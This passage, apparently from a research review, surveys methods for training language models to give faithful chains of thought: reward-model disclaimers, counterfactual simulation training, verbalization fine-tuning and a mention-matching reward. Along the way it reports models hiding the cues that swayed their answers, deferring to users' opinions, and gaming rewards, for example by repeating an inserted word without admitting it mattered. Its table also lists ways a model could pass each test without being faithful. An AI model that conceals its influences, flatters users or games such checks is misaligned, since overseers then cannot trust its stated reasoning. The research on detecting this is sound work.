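In one experiment, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model chose the best. Accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% for a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

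This doesn't show that selection made the model depend more on the solution, because accuracy without the solution also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%, and the advantage of having it shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The fall in acknowledgment amounts to about three of the 254 test problems. But the chosen responses almost never disclosed the solution, even though it still added 15 points to accuracy.

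BiasQA gives clearer evidence of harm. Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the prompt named a profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The effect of naming a profession therefore grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgment rose by only 7 points, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The researchers also used the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses as pairs for DPO. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't acknowledge it. When they took the majority answer of 16 samples, the rate of unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to 33.9% on Math Book and from 14.1% to 25.0% on BiasQA. With a different reward model, it rose to 34.0% on Math Book but fell to 9.8% on BiasQA, so the effect depends on both the reward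 model and the task.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

Ferreira and colleagues proposed giving the reward model the missing information. A program runs the language model again without the solution or profession. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scores it. The reward model can then also penalize use that the original response didn't disclose, without extra training.

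The researchers tried two rules for adding this disclaimer. The broad rule adds it whenever the original and new answers differ. The narrow rule adds it only if the original answer is correct or stereotypical and the new one is not. The narrow rule ignores irrelevant changes, such as a switch between two wrong answers, but it requires knowing which answer the forbidden information favors.

The table shows the results of choosing the best of 16 responses.

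| Input to the reward model | Math Book: correct | Math Book: acknowledged | BiasQA: stereotypical | BiasQA: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| Disclaimer, broad rule | 92.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 30.3% |
| Disclaimer, narrow rule | 87.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% | 29.0% |
| Response only, forbidden information removed from the prompt | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

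The narrow rule removed 41% of the forbidden information's effect on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from adding it to the right responses.

Acknowledgment hardly changed, however. The program adds the disclaimer whether or not the response already acknowledges the influence, so the model still gets no reward for acknowledging it. The method mostly selects responses that don't use the forbidden information. This is useful for enforcing a rule, but a response that breaks the rule is still unlikely to acknowledge it.

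After DPO with the narrow rule, explanations were unfaithful in 11.7% of cases on BiasQA, compared with 25.0% with the ordinary reward model. On Math Book, the rate was 32.5%, barely below the 33.9% with the ordinary reward model and still above the 27.2% before training. The method also requires someone to identify the forbidden information in advance and write a version of the prompt without it.

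### Rewarding rationales that predict the model

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, rewards disclosure directly. The method, called CST, uses counterfactual simulatability as a training signal and counts a rationale as faithful if the simulator predicts correctly. It has five steps:

1. The researchers create pairs of questions. In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual is the same question without it.
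2. The model answers both questions, writing a chain of thought before each answer.
3. Another language model acts as the simulator. It reads the original question, rationale and answer, then predicts the answer to the counterfactual.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale to state how the cue affected the answer. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
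5. The model trains on the faithful rationales as positive examples and the unfaithful ones as negative examples.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. For a question x with a faithful rationale and answer (r⁺, y⁺) and an unfaithful pair (r⁻, y⁻), training minimises:

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term falls as the faithful rationale becomes more probable, and the second falls as the unfaithful one becomes less probable. For example, −log(1 − p) falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The weight λ is 0.4, which makes negative examples count less, and the small constant ε prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero.

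R is the weight of the example. Hase and Potts set it to 5 when the rationale makes the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. To find these cases, they have the simulator predict again without the rationale.

In one example, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The question is whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user suggests that the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the act minor, and answered "no" without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

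The trained model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see why it answered "no" and predict that it would answer "yes" without the suggestion. CST rewards the model for reporting the suggestion's influence and does not try to reduce it. Ferreira and colleagues' disclaimers reduce the influence without making the model more open about it.

### How large is the gain on cues?

Hase and Potts measured success on cues with the G-mean:

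G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers for which the simulator detects the influence. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers for which the simulator detects none. A model scores zero if its rationales never indicate an influence or always indicate one.

On the natural language inference dataset SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the simulator falsely detected an influence in fewer than 3% of the cases without one. Assuming specificity was 97% throughout, the G-mean rose from about 34% to 92%. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the gain was 35 points. The simulator did not improve when it saw only the answers, so the gain came from the rationales.

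The skill also carried over to cues and subjects absent from training. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU questions, gained 47 points on medical exam questions. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by no more than 1 or 2 points.

Prompting was less effective than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by about 36. The model could therefore already report some influences when asked, but usually didn't.

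**Comparison with verbalization fine-tuning.** Turpin and colleagues introduced verbalization fine-tuning in 2025. An AI judge finds rationales that don't reveal a cue's influence, a language model rewrites them to admit it, and the target model is fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. In Hase and Potts' comparison on gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. CST produced more true admissions and fewer false ones.

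CST's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. They also measured the effect of the fine-tuning itself, whereas Ferreira and colleagues describe Turpin's method as preparation for later preference training. Turpin's method could still be useful if it kept models from learning concealment during that later training.

### Rewriting or waiting for a good sample

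CST could skip the rewriting and reward the best of several sampled rationales, but an untrained model may rarely disclose a cue. If it does so in one of every 20 rationales, eight samples will contain no disclosure about 66% of the time. In those cases, training can discourage the bad rationales but has no good one to reinforce.

Hase and Potts compared the two approaches on gpt-oss-120b, using eight samples per question when they omitted rewriting.

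| | Rewriting | Sampling only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on new cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average rationale length (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

Sampling seems to have favored longer rationales because they were more likely to mention the cue. Rewriting added the disclosure without making the rationale longer.

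In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a similar obstacle when they used GRPO to train a model to decide whether to join a group conversation. The model learned nothing from a prompt if every sampled response contained the same wrong decision. Rewriting avoids this only when the rewriter succeeds. In CST, it succeeded almost every time for cues, but no more than 70% to 80% of the time for more general questions.

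### Small gains on general questions

In the second version of CST, a language model writes the counterfactual questions. It might reverse a question or ask about a different object. The researchers keep only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagree, so the simulator can't succeed just by giving its own answer.

Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points in this setting, and not all of that came from better rationales. The benefit of reading the rationale rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethical questions. On another set of ethical questions and on legal questions, the model's answers became easier to predict even without its rationales. On MMLU, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly.

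Karvonen and colleagues cite the difference between 35 and 2 points as evidence that results on planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. The two figures come from different measures, so their ratio means little, but the concern is justified. A planted cue such as a professor's opinion stands out as something a rationale might need to mention, while an ordinary question has dozens of details that a researcher could change.

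Another experiment by Hase and Potts supports this explanation. They put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original, so the rationale had to describe in advance how a cue would affect the answer. At test time, the model had to predict which cue would appear. A rationale about a comment in the answer key was useless if the counterfactual question contained a professor's opinion.

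### Cues that argue against an answer

CST also did poorly on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment beside it reading "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues in favor of an option did (22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favor, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against.

Hase and Potts trained the model on the same four cues they tested, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of examples. The model learned the training questions perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new questions. The researchers connect the result with earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

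The result also limits what we can infer from the successes, because a model that had learned to report whatever changed its answer should report both kinds of cue. This model seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps to recognize a recommendation and report when it follows one.

### Rewarding a mention when it matters

Cheah and colleagues turned their insertion test into a simpler reward, with no simulator. The explanation earns:

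- 1 if it mentions the insertion and the answer changed
- 1 if it doesn't mention the insertion and the answer stayed the same
- 0 otherwise

The model explains an answer it has already given, and GRPO compares 16 explanations for each prompt. Unlike MARIO, this method doesn't reward an explanation for supporting the correct answer. Half the training examples contain influential insertions, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, receives an average reward of only 0.5.

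The researchers trained separate models on two kinds of inserted text, random words and remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion influences the model's answer and whether the rationale mentions it.

| Model | Insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
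| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Someone's opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | Someone's opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets. On new ones, training with random words barely helped, while training with opinions helped Qwen a lot and Llama modestly. The inserted opinions follow a few fixed patterns, so they are probably easier than arbitrary adverbs to recognize in unfamiliar questions.

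The effect of training on one kind of insertion carried over only slightly to the other. Llama trained on opinions reached 0.178 on random words, and Llama trained on random words reached 0.057 on opinions. The full results don't support the suggestion in the paper's discussion that training on random words taught Llama a general rule about disclosure. The discussion bases this on the 0.178, but it has swapped the two results.

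### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to detect influences. They gave a model both versions of a question and taught it to predict, "Yes" or "No", whether the insertion had changed its answer. For Qwen, the correlation between these predictions and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted random words, and from −0.049 to 0.592 for inserted opinions. But when asked to explain their answers, the trained models usually left out the influence or denied it.

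Detecting an insertion is a different task from explaining an answer. In the detection task, the prompt points out the insertion, includes the question without it and requires a one-word reply. To explain an answer, the model has to identify the important word from a single version of the question and mention it in a paragraph. Training on "Yes" and "No" makes the correct one-word reply more likely, but doesn't reward an explanation that contains the same information. A model can therefore learn to answer a direct question about an influence without changing the explanations it writes.

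Karvonen and colleagues found a similar difference with more varied prompts. When they trained models to predict whether a specific edit would change their behavior, the skill carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted cues. Training on written explanations raised the larger model's accuracy at identifying a cue's influence from 0.59 to 0.68 but didn't help the smaller one. On other behaviors, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

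### Copying, length and outdated labels

A model could earn Cheah and colleagues' reward by copying the question whenever it detects an influence. They checked for this by measuring the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the prompt. This share did not rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influence.

The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to include an irrelevant word by accident, which helps keep the reward high. It may also leave out context that a reader needs, but the researchers did not collect human ratings to check this.

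One of the paper's examples shows a problem that neither check would detect. Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option changed Llama's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and does not mention that the inserted word influenced it, but it earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially".

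Another source of doubt is that the labels may become outdated during training. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer. As the model changes, an insertion labeled influential may stop having any effect, but the model will still be rewarded for mentioning it. They acknowledge that they did not measure this drift.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that old labels may do less harm than expected. The researchers train a model on fixed descriptions of how removing a cue affected its original answers, then test whether its new descriptions better match its original or current behavior. According to the paper's subtitle, the training "tracks behavioral change despite fixed supervision". However, the model is answering a direct question about a cue, so the result may not apply to ordinary explanations.

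### Passing the test without becoming faithful

Each method rewards something related to faithfulness and leaves something else unmeasured.

| Method | What it rewards or imitates | What it doesn't measure | How a model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers for the reward model | Good responses that don't depend on the forbidden information | Other influences, and whether the response is open about them | Stop using that information but keep hiding other influences |
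| Verbalization fine-tuning | Rationales rewritten to admit a cue | Whether the model also admits cues that had no effect | Admit every cue |
| CST | Rationales that let a simulator predict another answer | Influences that the paired questions don't vary | Learn to comment on obvious hints |
| Matching mention to influence | Mentioning an insertion only when it changed the answer | What the explanation says about the insertion | Repeat the word without saying that it mattered |

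CST is less likely to reward empty mentions because the simulator has to predict an answer, and "a professor prefers B" may not be enough to show that the model would otherwise have chosen A. But this depends on the simulator using the rationale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as simulators can bypass the explanations they receive. That study covers concept-based explanations of text classifiers, so the problem may take a different form with chains of thought. Hase and Potts partly guard against it by including a comparison with a simulator that doesn't see the rationale.

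CST's weighting can also encourage models to follow cues, the behavior that the rationale is supposed to disclose. A rationale usually affects the simulator's prediction only when a cue has changed the answer, so those examples get the most weight. Training on them makes the model more likely to disclose the cue, but also more likely to give the cued answer. Hase and Potts report that weights above 5 can make cues more influential, while at 5 their influence stayed about the same in sufficiently large models.

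One advantage of CST over Cheah and colleagues' method is that the rationale comes before the answer. If the model writes that it will defer to the user, writing this can make it more likely to defer. Training might therefore make the rationale accurate partly by changing how the model decides, which would still help readers.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) builds on this idea by changing training, rather than the reward, so that information relevant to the answer has to pass through the chain of thought. It reports that this made shortcut use more visible in the text, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning could raise the reward while leaving many shortcuts unmentioned.

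Training a model to make its answer depend on its reasoning isn't enough to make that reasoning faithful. Mendi and Bent gave their model a bonus when its decision after finishing its reasoning differed from its decision when the reasoning was cut short. When it should have stayed silent, the untrained model joined the conversation 98.9% of the time if it didn't reason first and 23.2% of the time if it did. Cutting the reasoning short could therefore change the decision just by changing how the model operates, whatever the reasoning said. The bonus also didn't improve the decisions by more than the normal variation between training runs.

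No one appears to have independently replicated CST or Cheah and colleagues' method yet. The position paper *Position* (2026) treats tests like CST's as forms of self-consistency and recommends training models on such measures. Such training would make rationales more useful for predicting behavior, but Parcalabescu and Frank's objection would still apply, since a model's outputs can agree without revealing how it produced them.

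*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines this question using the model's internal activations. The researchers copied activations from one run to another, measured how far this restored the model's answer, and compared the effect with whether the chain of thought acknowledged an authority's opinion. The correlation was 0.006 across all 30 examples and 0.577 (p = 0.104) among the nine in which the opinion had changed the answer. With only nine examples, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.9. The researchers had also selected examples with large internal effects, and they conclude that the question remains unresolved.
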